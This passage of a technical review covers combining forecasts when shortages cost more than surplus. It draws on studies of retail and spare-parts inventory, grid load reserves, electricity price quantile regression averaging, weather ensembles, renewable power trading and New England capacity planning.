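A planner bases the safety stock on past forecast errors, but future errors often do not resemble them. Barrow and Kourentzes cite work by Makridakis and Winkler that found a correlation of only about 0.2 between a method's accuracy on the data used to fit it and its accuracy afterwards. If past errors have a standard deviation of 10 and future errors 14, safety stock meant to give a 90% service level gives 82%.

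Barrow and Kourentzes compared single and combined forecasts for 229 products from a British maker of household and personal care goods. They fitted six forecasting methods to 104 weeks of sales, combined them by the mean, the median and various fitted weights, and tested the forecasts on the next 69 weeks. On average, the combinations needed less safety stock than the single methods. The combinations' past errors were also a good guide to their later errors, unlike those of the single methods. According to a blogger's summary of the paper, the median did best among the combinations for accuracy and bias.

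Probably the strongest practical reason to combine forecasts for inventory is that a planner can rely on the combination's past errors to set the right safety stock, even when the combination is no more accurate than the best single method. The findings on safety stock are also the closest test of ordering the median plus a margin based on past errors, although they concern combinations in general, not the median specifically.

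Trapero and colleagues combine estimates of the safety stock instead of forecasts of demand. They make one demand forecast by exponential smoothing and estimate the quantile of its error over the lead time in two ways. The first, kernel density estimation on past errors, can handle lopsided errors. The second, a GARCH model, predicts the spread of the next error from the size of recent ones, so it responds when demand becomes more volatile. The safety stock is a weighted sum of the two estimates, with weights chosen to minimise pinball loss at the target service level. The weights need not sum to one. If the two estimates are 8 and 14 units and the fitted weights are 0.5 and 0.6, the safety stock is 12.4 units.

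On real demand data, the main problem at short lead times was that errors were not normal, and the combination came closer to the target service level with less stock and fewer unfilled orders. At long lead times, the main problem was changing volatility. The combination still had a lower pinball loss at most levels, but it did not improve on GARCH alone at the 99% level. Fitted weights could plausibly fail there because errors beyond the 0.99 quantile are rare.

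Better estimates of the safety margin can save a lot even without combining forecasts. Trapero and colleagues cite a study at Intel in which kernel density estimation reduced safety stocks by about 15%.

### Weighted pools

Two studies measure what a pool of probabilistic forecasts does to inventory costs. Wang, Kang and Petropoulos (2023), in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand*, used daily sales of 28,903 products in Walmart stores. Demand for many of them was intermittent, with many days of no sales. Nine methods forecast the distribution of demand for 28 days. The researchers combined the distributions by probability averaging, either with equal weights or with weights fitted to the previous 28 days. They then stocked the critical fractile of the combined distribution each day and counted the cost of surplus and lost sales, with a surplus unit costing 1. The table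 gives total cost divided by total sales:

| Method | Shortage cost 4 | Shortage cost 9 | Shortage cost 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest of the nine single methods | 1.551 | 2.174 | 2.891 |
| Equal weights | 1.522 | 2.168 | 2.863 |
| Weights fitted to accuracy over the whole distribution | 1.550 | 2.194 | 2.909 |
| Weights fitted to accuracy in the upper tail | 1.675 | 2.464 | 3.266 |
| Weights fitted to cost | 1.517 | 2.146 | 2.826 |

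Equal weights led to lower inventory costs than all nine single methods at every cost ratio, though always by less than 2%. Weights fitted to accuracy over the whole distribution gave the most accurate forecasts, with an error 10% lower than equal weights on a version of the CRPS for whole numbers, but their inventory costs were 1% to 2% higher. For a product that rarely sells, the accuracy of the distribution depends mostly on predicting the zeros well, while the cost depends on the days when someone buys it.

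Weights fitted to the upper tail did not solve this, although they concentrate on demand above the 0.9 quantile. They led to inventory costs 10% to 14% higher than equal weights did. One likely reason is that only about three of the 28 days used for fitting could be expected to fall in that range.

Fitting the weights to cost gave the lowest cost, but the improvement over equal weights was at most 1.3%. It also left too little stock to reach the 95% service-level target.

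Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, repeated the exercise with four methods, two that resample past demand and two that assume a Poisson or negative binomial distribution. They used the same Walmart products and 5,000 monthly series of demand for Royal Air Force spare parts. They also searched for weights that do well on both accuracy and cost. They first found the sets of weights that could not be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other, then chose the set whose results were closest to the best value on each.

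| Data and shortage cost | Cheapest single method | Equal weights | Weights fitted to cost | Weights fitted to accuracy and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, 4 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
| Walmart, 9 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| Walmart, 19 | 129.1 | 124.5 | 121.6 | 122.3 |
| Spare parts, 4 | 30.8 | 35.5 | 32.2 | 33.9 |
| Spare parts, 9 | 70.9 | 73.1 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| Spare parts, 19 | 135.1 | 132.7 | 135.9 | 134.4 |

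In three of the six rows, a single method was cheaper than every combination. The planner could not have relied on finding it, because the cheapest method for spare parts was different at each cost ratio.

Weights that balanced accuracy and cost led to almost the same inventory costs as weights fitted to cost alone, and to much more accurate forecasts. For Walmart at a shortage cost of 9, fitting to cost alone saved less than 0.1% compared with balancing the two, and made the accuracy score 47% worse. The rankings changed little when the true shortage cost was up to 20% above or below the one the planner assumed.

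The equally weighted pool did better as shortages became more expensive. For spare parts, it cost 15% more than the cheapest single method at a shortage cost of 4 and 2% less at a shortage cost of 19. This is probably partly because averaging probabilities gives wide distributions, which lead to extra stock that pays off more when shortages are expensive.

The first row for spare parts shows that a low cost can mean little. The method that cost 30.8 had an average surplus of 0.2 units and an average shortage of 7.6, so it hardly stocked anything. The Royal Air Force data contain no costs, and the researchers used the same ratios as for Walmart. Running out of a part that an aircraft needs to fly presumably costs more than four times as much as storing it.

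Neither study tested a median or a quantile average. Wang, Kang and Petropoulos avoided combining quantiles because the result might not be a whole number. Averaging can cause this problem, but the median of an odd number of whole-number quantiles is always one of those quantiles, and so a whole number.

The published costs still give an upper limit on the cost of quantile averaging. For spare parts at a shortage cost of 4, the four single methods cost 33.9 on average, the equal-weighted probability average cost 35.5, and the average with weights fitted to accuracy cost 36.2. Averaging the four methods' own orders could not have cost more than 33.9, apart from any effect of rounding to whole parts, because of the guarantee for averaging quantiles at the critical fractile.

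Both studies treat every day or month as a separate decision, with no lead time and no stock carried over. Their costs therefore overstate what a grocer loses by overstocking if the surplus can be sold the next day.

### Mean or median for slow-moving goods

Li, Kang and colleagues (2022) do test the median in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*. They ran twelve standard methods on the spare parts and on 30,490 Walmart series. Judged by squared error, the median's point forecasts were 1% to 2% better than the mean's on spare parts and 1% worse on Walmart sales. On spare parts, neither beat the best single method at any horizon.

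The upper quantiles matter more for stock. Li and colleagues built each method's quantile forecast by adding a quantile of its past errors to its point forecast. They scored the methods and the combinations by pinball loss, divided by each series' average change from one period to the next. They did not simulate inventory, but the table is a rough guide to newsvendor cost when every series counts equally.

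| Data and quantile level | Mean of twelve | Median of twelve | Best single method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare parts, 0.75 | 0.629 | 0.532 | 0.404 |
| Spare parts, 0.835 | 0.609 | 0.531 | 0.447 |
| Spare parts, 0.975 | 0.347 | 0.345 | 0.348 |
| Spare parts, 0.995 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.183 |
| Walmart, 0.75 | 0.569 | 0.556 | 0.561 |
| Walmart, 0.835 | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.504 |
| Walmart, 0.975 | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.169 |
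| Walmart, 0.995 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.053 |

The median was better than the mean in six of the eight rows, but only the first two differences are large. At the 0.835 level, almost the same as the critical fractile in VN2, the median's loss on spare parts was 13% lower. The pool included a naive method that repeats the last observed value and had a loss of 1.296 at that level, more than twice the mean's. This method forecasts high demand for every month after someone has ordered a part. The median limits the effect of these forecasts, as it does with the corrupted sales record.

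The median was still 19% worse than the best single method in that row. Four of the twelve methods were variants of Croston's method, which forecasts the size of orders separately from the gaps between them, and all four scored between 0.447 and 0.449. The good methods were a minority, so the median of all twelve could fall outside their range. Li and colleagues also trained a model to weight the methods based on how they disagreed. Its loss at this level was 15% lower than the median's on spare parts and 9% lower on Walmart sales, but on spare parts it only matched Croston's method.

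Jiang and colleagues recommend setting stock at an upper quantile across point forecasts, but none of these studies did so. Those that used upper quantiles took them from forecast errors or from predicted distributions of demand.

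## How do energy planners combine forecasts when shortage costs more than surplus?

Energy planners estimate quantiles of the outcome from past errors or simulated weather, then choose which quantile to act on based on the costs of error. Those costs are often harder to determine than the quantiles, because a blackout has no market price and the cost of generating less wind power than a trader has sold changes every half-hour.

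### Grid load and reserves

A grid operator schedules power stations a day ahead to meet its forecast of load, the total demand for electricity. It also keeps a reserve of extra capacity that can start up at short notice. A forecast that is too high wastes fuel, but one that is too low forces the operator to buy emergency power, which can cost more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh), or in the worst case to cut customers off.

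Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, turn these costs into a target quantile for California. If $\rho$ is the cost of forecasting one MWh too little divided by the cost of forecasting one MWh too much, the critical fractile is

$$q=\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

To estimate $\rho$, they compared day-ahead and real-time prices over 8,736 hours of 2025. A utility that buys too little a day ahead has to buy the rest in real time, and pays extra if the price has risen, while one that buys too much has to sell the excess, and loses money if the price has fallen. The average rise divided by the average fall was between 0.71 and 0.78, depending on the region. This implies a target quantile between 0.41 and 0.44, so on market prices alone, California's utilities should have aimed slightly below the median.

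Hong and Lee advise against setting the target quantile from average prices alone, because those prices leave out most of the cost of a blackout. They multiply the price ratio by a "reliability premium" of at least 1, which the operator chooses, and never let the target fall below the median. With a price ratio of 0.78, the operator needs a premium of about 3.8 to reach the 0.75 quantile and 11.5 to reach the 0.9 quantile. The premium therefore affects the target far more than the market data do. It is a judgement about how bad a shortage would be, and using the formula at least requires the operator to state that judgement explicitly.

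Raising the forecast can make a grid look safer than it is, which Hong and Lee call "fake safety". Suppose an operator forecasts 30,000 MW and needs a reserve of 4,000 MW based on its past errors, for a total of 34,000 MW. If it adds 2,000 MW to every forecast, the reserve it needs falls to 2,000 MW, but the total is still 34,000 MW.

They found it in their own models. They first trained four neural networks to minimise squared error, then retrained them with pinball loss at the 0.025, 0.5 and 0.975 levels, giving the two outer levels four times the weight of the median. In a third version, they added a penalty for median forecasts that were too high on average or too often. The table gives the reserve that would have covered the shortfall in 99.5% of cases, as a share of the forecast, and then the average amount by which the forecast was too high:

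| Network | Squared error | Pinball loss | Pinball loss with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Mamba | 16.3%, 244 MW | 13.7%, 405 MW | 12.8%, 508 MW |
| PowerMamba | 12.9%, 371 MW | 13.7%, 480 MW | 7.4%, 2,027 MW |
| Mamba-ProbTSF | 14.9%, 177 MW | 14.2%, 355 MW | 17.5%, −326 MW |
| iTransformer | 28.7%, 109 MW | 13.8%, 1,862 MW | 15.2%, 456 MW |

Pinball loss halved iTransformer's reserve requirement, but the model's forecasts were too high 79% of the time. The penalty removed most of that bias and kept most of the reserve reduction. But two of the four networks forecast higher with the penalty than without it, and PowerMamba's forecasts were too high 94% of the time. Penalizing bias on past data evidently does not guarantee that it stays limited on new data, so an operator has to keep measuring the bias.

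Hong and Lee report forecast errors but not financial costs or outages, and they test single networks rather than pools of models. But an operator who scheduled to a high quantile across several load models would see the same false improvement in its reserve. It is clearer to schedule to the median forecast and state the reserve separately.

### Electricity prices and quantile regression averaging

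Retailers, battery owners and power station operators also need to know how high or low tomorrow's electricity prices might go. Forecasters often estimate these quantiles by quantile regression averaging, the method from the first section, which regresses past prices on the models' point forecasts separately for each quantile level. They often fit a separate set of regressions for each hour of the day.

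The separate fits can put the quantiles out of order. Suppose two models forecast prices of 80 and 120, and the fitted formulas are

$$\hat Q(0.8)=-10+0.6x_1+0.8x_2,\qquad \hat Q(0.9)=20+0.5x_1+0.5x_2.$$

They give a 0.8 quantile of 134 and a 0.9 quantile of 120, which is impossible. Sorting makes them 120 and 134. This always improves the total score, as a rewriting of the pinball loss shows:

$$L_\alpha(x,y)=\max(x-y,0)-\alpha\,(x-y).$$

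Swapping the two forecasts leaves the sum of the first terms unchanged, but the second terms subtract more when the larger forecast is paired with the larger $\alpha$. Here the swap lowers the total loss by (0.9 − 0.8) × (134 − 120) = 1.4, whatever the price turns out to be.

*A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023) traces the method to a 2014 regression by Nowotarski and colleagues that minimised absolute error, which is equivalent to quantile regression at the 0.5 level. Nowotarski and Weron then extended it to other levels. According to *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), they developed the method for Team Poland's entry in the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014, where teams using variants of it took the top two places for price forecasting. Liu and colleagues applied it to load forecasting in 2017, using a pool of closely related models.

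Quantile regression averaging does badly when it combines many nearly identical models. In *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, Lipiecki and Uniejewski forecast German prices from 2020 to 2024 with 25 neural networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. Each regression had 26 coefficients, fitted to 364 past days. A quantile regression of that size normally passes exactly through 26 of the past prices, and at the 0.99 level at most three lie above it. Those 26 prices match exactly only because they were used in the fit, so on new days prices can exceed the supposed 0.99 quantile several times as often as they should.

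The next table compares the plain method with alternatives. The first score is the CRPS, averaged over the five years, and the second is the average pinball loss at the two ends of a 98% interval. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Whole distribution | 98% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of past errors added to the forecast | 6.17 | 1.002 |
| Probability average of 25 distributions, one per network | 6.10 | 1.180 |
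| Plain quantile regression averaging | 6.26 | 1.088 |
| Networks averaged first, then quantile regression on the average | 5.96 | 0.855 |
| Quantile regression with a penalty on large coefficients | 5.87 | 0.788 |
| Quantile regression with no negative coefficients | 5.88 | 0.781 |

Plain quantile regression averaging had the worst score for the whole distribution, behind even the simple method of adding past errors to a forecast. Its score was 6% worse than that of the version with no negative coefficients, which sensibly assumes that a higher forecast from one of the models should never lower the combined quantile. The gap was greatest in the tails, where a planner with expensive shortages most needs accuracy. There, plain averaging's interval score was 39% worse.

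Averaging the networks' forecasts first leaves only two coefficients per quantile level and fixes much of the problem. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) cites Serafin and colleagues, who also found that averaging first beats the full regression when all the forecasts come from one model fitted to different lengths of history.

On average, the improved regressions used only three or four of the 25 network forecasts, mostly the highest and the lowest. They tended to use the highest for the upper quantiles and the lowest for the lower ones. So a high forecast in the pool carries some information about how high the price could go, as a planner who takes a cross-model quantile assumes. Unlike that planner, the regression learns from past prices how far to adjust its estimate.

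*Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023) lists overly narrow intervals as the method's other weakness, and notes that the penalty on coefficients only partly corrects it. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) cite a study of Nordic prices by Kath and Ziel in which the method's 90% intervals contained the price only 80.9% of the time. Conformal prediction, which moves the ends of an interval by an amount based on recent misses, contained the price between 89.5% and 90.3% of the time, with wider intervals.

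Agrawal and O'Sullivan's own study shows the method at its best. They forecast prices for every hour of 2025 in Britain's day-ahead market with three models that differ much more than 25 copies of one network do. The models are a neural network that learns a smooth distribution of prices, a quantile regression forest that takes its quantiles from actual past prices in similar conditions, and a standard regression benchmark. The regression that combines them uses their quantile forecasts as inputs, not their point forecasts.

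Prices rose above £200 per MWh in 52 hours of that year, with a maximum of £620. The table shows how often each 90% interval contained the price in those hours:

| Forecast | Share of the 52 hours inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 6% |
| Neural network | 12% |
| Neural network after conformal prediction | 19% |
| Quantile regression forest | 71% |
| Quantile regression averaging of all three | 65% |

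The benchmark's interval contained the price 89.3% of the time over the whole year, almost exactly as intended, but almost never during the spikes. Conformal prediction helped little during the spikes because it moved the interval by the same amount in every hour. The combination had lower coverage than the forest, but its CRPS was 21% lower than the benchmark's.

The median of the three models' upper quantiles would have missed most of the spikes. The benchmark missed 94% of them and the neural network 88%, so both missed at least 82%. In those hours both forecasts were presumably too low, which made the median too low as well, so it could have covered at most 18% of the spikes. The forest was the outlier and was right, and the regression could learn from past prices when to rely on it. This evidence is limited, though, because it comes from only 52 hours in one year, and price spikes tend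 to last several hours at a time.

Comparisons with plain averaging are less favourable to quantile regression. In the German study, the probability average of 25 distributions had a better CRPS than plain quantile regression averaging in all five years, although its 98% interval was worse. The two approaches also build each model's distribution differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the combination. Agrawal and O'Sullivan also describe an Irish study by O'Connor and colleagues, in which a plain average of the interval bounds from two kinds of method had the best interval score for day-ahead prices (38.37), only slightly ahead of the best single methods (38.43 and 38.55).

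All of these price studies measure forecast accuracy. None of the results above shows how much money a better price quantile would have earned or saved.

### Weather ensembles

Wind and solar power forecasts start from weather forecasts. Weather centres run their model many times from slightly different starting conditions, because nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly. Each run, or member, is a complete forecast of how tomorrow's weather might develop, and the set of members is a weather ensemble.

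Ensemble members are meant to resemble draws from the distribution of the outcome, so a quantile of the members can serve as a quantile of the outcome. If 19 members were exactly such draws, the 18th lowest wind speed would be the 0.9 quantile.

In practice, the members are usually too close together. They start from different conditions but share one model of the atmosphere and its flaws, so they tend to miss in the same direction. If the spread of a large ensemble is only 70% of what it should be, its 0.9 quantile covers the outcome about 82% of the time. A forecaster can check the spread by counting how often the outcome falls outside the members' range. With 19 correctly spread members, that should happen on 10% of days. If it happens on 25%, the forecaster can multiply each member's distance from the ensemble's mean by a factor fitted to past outcomes. For a spread of 70%, the factor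 is 1/0.7 = 1.43, so a member 4 metres per second above the mean moves to 5.7 above it.

Turning wind into power brings in another difference between means and quantiles. Until a turbine reaches full output, its power grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed. If three members forecast speeds of 6, 8 and 10, their cubes are 216, 512 and 1,000. The median of the cubes is 512, the cube of the median speed. The mean of the cubes is 576, which is 12.5% more than the cube of the mean speed. A forecaster who wants the median power can therefore convert the median wind speed, but one who wants the mean has to convert every member first. (Neither shortcut works in a gale, when turbines shut down.)

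### Selling wind and solar power

A wind farm usually sells its power a day ahead, before anyone knows how much it will generate. Suppose the day-ahead price is $\pi_D$, the farm can sell any surplus only at a lower price $\pi_+$, and it has to buy any shortfall at a higher price $\pi_-$. Selling one more MWh a day ahead gains $\pi_D-\pi_+$ if the farm generates more than it has sold, and loses $\pi_--\pi_D$ if it generates less. The best amount to sell is the quantile of generation at the level where these balance:

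$$F(x)=\frac{\pi_D-\pi_+}{\pi_--\pi_+}.$$

With a day-ahead price of £60, a surplus price of £50 and a shortfall price of £100, each unit of surplus costs the farm £10 and each unit of shortfall costs £40. The quantile level is therefore 10/50 = 0.2, so the farm should sell an amount that its output will exceed on 80% of days. If the surplus price is £30 and the shortfall price £70, the level rises to 0.75. This is the newsvendor rule, but the trader doesn't know the prices in advance and has to forecast them too.

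Britain has a single imbalance price, $\pi_S$, for both surpluses and shortfalls. A farm that knew this price would be above the day-ahead price would do best to sell nothing a day ahead, whatever the quantiles of its forecast. Traders don't do this on a large scale because their own imbalances move the price.

Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, built this effect into a contest. For three months in 2024, entrants forecast and sold the output of a portfolio of about 3.6 GW, made up of the Hornsea 1 wind farm in the North Sea and the solar panels of East England. Every morning they submitted nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and a bid for each half-hour of the next day. If they sold $x$ MWh and the portfolio generated $y$, their revenue was

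$$R=x\,\pi_D+(y-x)\big(\pi_S-0.07\,(y-x)\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero and taking expectations gives the best bid:

$$x=E[y]-\frac{E[\pi_S-\pi_D]}{0.14}.$$

If a trader expects the imbalance price to be £7 above the day-ahead price, the best bid is 50 MWh below expected generation, which is the 0.31 quantile if generation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 MWh. The best quantile to bid changes every half-hour with the expected prices. If the trader expects the two prices to be equal, the best bid is the mean of generation, because the cost of an imbalance grows with its square. Many entrants bid their median instead, which is close to the mean unless the distribution is lopsided.

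Of the 66 teams that took part, 24 finished. The table lists seven of the ten highest-earning teams, in order of revenue. The forecast score is the average pinball loss over the nine quantiles, so lower is better.

| Team | Forecast score (place) | Revenue per MWh generated | Amount sold, relative to generation | Average revenue in the worst 5% of half-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 (1st) | £54.51 | 1.01 | −£4,547 |
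| Rnt | 24.64 (3rd) | £54.15 | 0.99 | −£4,657 |
| GEB | 25.16 (4th) | £54.08 | 1.01 | −£4,347 |
| UI BUD | 23.18 (2nd) | £54.01 | 1.03 | −£4,533 |
| quantopia | 25.38 (6th) | £53.95 | 0.96 | −£3,431 |
| Ihubex | outside the top ten | £53.75 | 1.04 | −£5,518 |
| ProbProfit | outside the top ten | £53.68 | 0.95 | −£3,647 |

The best forecaster earned the most, but the second-best came fourth in revenue. Among teams with reasonable forecasts, each 1 MWh reduction in the forecast score was associated with about £180,000 more revenue, only 0.2% of the roughly £88.8 million that SVK earned.

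Choosing the bid well was worth more. SVK, Ihubex and GEB each earned over £500,000 more than they would have by bidding their median, a gain that Browell and colleagues equate to improving the forecast by more than 10%. The teams had only a slight ability to predict prices. SVK moved its bid in the right direction from its median 56% of the time, using a model trained on the bids that would have been best in the past to turn forecasts directly into a bid. A perfect forecast of generation alone would have earned £92.0 million, and perfect bids £105.2 million.

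The last two columns show how shortages and surpluses differ. When the whole country is short of power, the imbalance price can be very high, and a trader who has sold too much must buy the shortfall at that price. The two teams that sold about 5% less than they generated had the smallest losses in the worst half-hours, and the team that sold the most had the largest. The organisers' own reference entry, quantopia, earned 1% less per MWh than SVK, but its losses in the worst half-hours were a quarter smaller.

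The winner, SVK, used weather forecasts from three sources, one of them an ensemble from the Norwegian weather service. For each source, it trained a model to forecast all nine quantiles, separately for wind and solar. That gave 27 quantile forecasts each for wind and solar, and SVK fitted a quantile regression on all 27 for each of the nine target levels. Adding the Norwegian forecasts reduced the pinball loss by 8% in tests on 2023 data. This shows that another source helped, but not necessarily that the ensemble's spread did. The team that came third in trading and fourth in forecasting used no outside data, according to its paper, *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025).

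SVK then added the wind and solar quantiles at each level, although the sum of two quantiles is not generally the same quantile of the total. Correcting for this made very little difference in SVK's tests.

Rnt, which came second in trading, mostly bid its median, but its forecasts came from its own AI weather models, which few traders use. The imbalance price depends partly on the whole market's wind forecast errors. If everyone overestimates the wind, the country runs short of power and the price rises when they all have to buy. A forecast whose errors differ from the market's is therefore worth more than its accuracy suggests, and a median of the models everyone else uses would not have this advantage.

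Some errors were common to every entrant. On 23 March 2024, Hornsea 1 stopped generating for seven hours because the price of electricity was negative. None of the teams had predicted the stoppage, so no way of combining their forecasts could have helped.

### Capacity years ahead

Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so grid operators also forecast the highest load of future summers and winters. ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern US states, publishes two peak forecasts for each season. The peak has an even chance of exceeding the 50/50 forecast and a 10% chance of exceeding the 90/10 forecast. The operator's *New England power system prepared for summer heat* (2026) gives an expected summer 2026 peak of 25,228 MW in normal weather and 26,473 MW in above-average weather.

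Rojo (2025), in *Overview of the Long-Term Load Forecast Methodology*, explains how the operator derives the two percentiles from 70 years of past weather, after adjusting the temperature and humidity for climate change. For each future year, the operator simulates hourly load under each of the 70 weather years, including the effects of electric cars, heat pumps and rooftop solar panels, and takes the highest summer hour and the highest winter hour from each simulation. The 50th percentile of the 70 summer peaks is the summer's 50/50 forecast, and the 90th percentile is the 90/10 forecast, with about seven simulated peaks above it.

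This is a quantile across simulated outcomes, like a quantile across a weather ensemble, but the 70 outcomes differ only in their weather. They all share one climate scenario and one forecast of how many people will buy electric cars and heat pumps. The operator had ten climate scenarios, made by five climate models under two assumptions about emissions. It chose one with moderate, fairly steady warming instead of combining them.

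A 90/10 forecast can leave out as much uncertainty as it includes. Rojo (2026) reports in *2026 Final Draft Load Forecast* that the new 50/50 forecast for the 2035 winter peak is 861 MW lower than the previous year's forecast, partly because the operator now expects slower growth in electric cars and heat pumps after federal support for them expired. By comparison, the gap between the 50/50 and 90/10 winter peaks for 2027, which the operator calculated by an older method, is 876 MW.

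If the uncertainty about these trends had a standard deviation of 861 MW, and the effects of both the trends and the weather were normally distributed, the 90/10 forecast would have to be about 1,400 MW above the 50/50 forecast instead of 876 MW. An operator could allow for this uncertainty by simulating the 70 weather years under several growth forecasts and taking the 90th percentile of all the simulated peaks combined. This is a form of probability averaging, which suits forecasts that make competing assumptions about the future.

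A planner can rarely check such a forecast, because each summer has only one peak. From 2015 to 2024, New England's summer peaks ranged from 23,968 to 25,899 MW, according to a briefing by ISO New England (2026). On 24 June 2025, load reached 26,586 MW, more than the operator's forecast for above-average conditions. ISO New England's *Summer 2025 recap* (2025) reports that some power stations also failed or cut their output, and reserves fell short for more than three hours. Nobody lost power, but the event triggered about $97.1 million in charges under capacity market rules. Those charges mostly move money between suppliers, so they do not measure what the forecast error cost.

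One summer peak above the 90/10 forecast does not show that the forecast was too low, since this should happen about once in ten years. Even a decade of results would be weak evidence. If the true chance of exceeding the forecast were 20% a year instead of 10%, three or more exceedances in ten years would happen only 32% of the time, compared with 7% if the forecast were right. ISO New England also changed its method for the 2025 forecast, so very few seasons have tested the new one. *Hot weather updates* (ISO New England, 2026) lists a 2026 peak of 25,351 MW as of 3 July, close to the 50/50 forecast.

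The operator can use many thousands of past hours to test how its model relates load to the weather, but not to test its forecast of how many heat pumps people will buy by 2035. According to ISO New England's *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’* (2026), the region has not yet had the data-centre growth seen elsewhere. With no past growth to learn from, the operator asks the companies that own the transmission lines which projects are planned, and reduces each project's stated size according to how far along it is.
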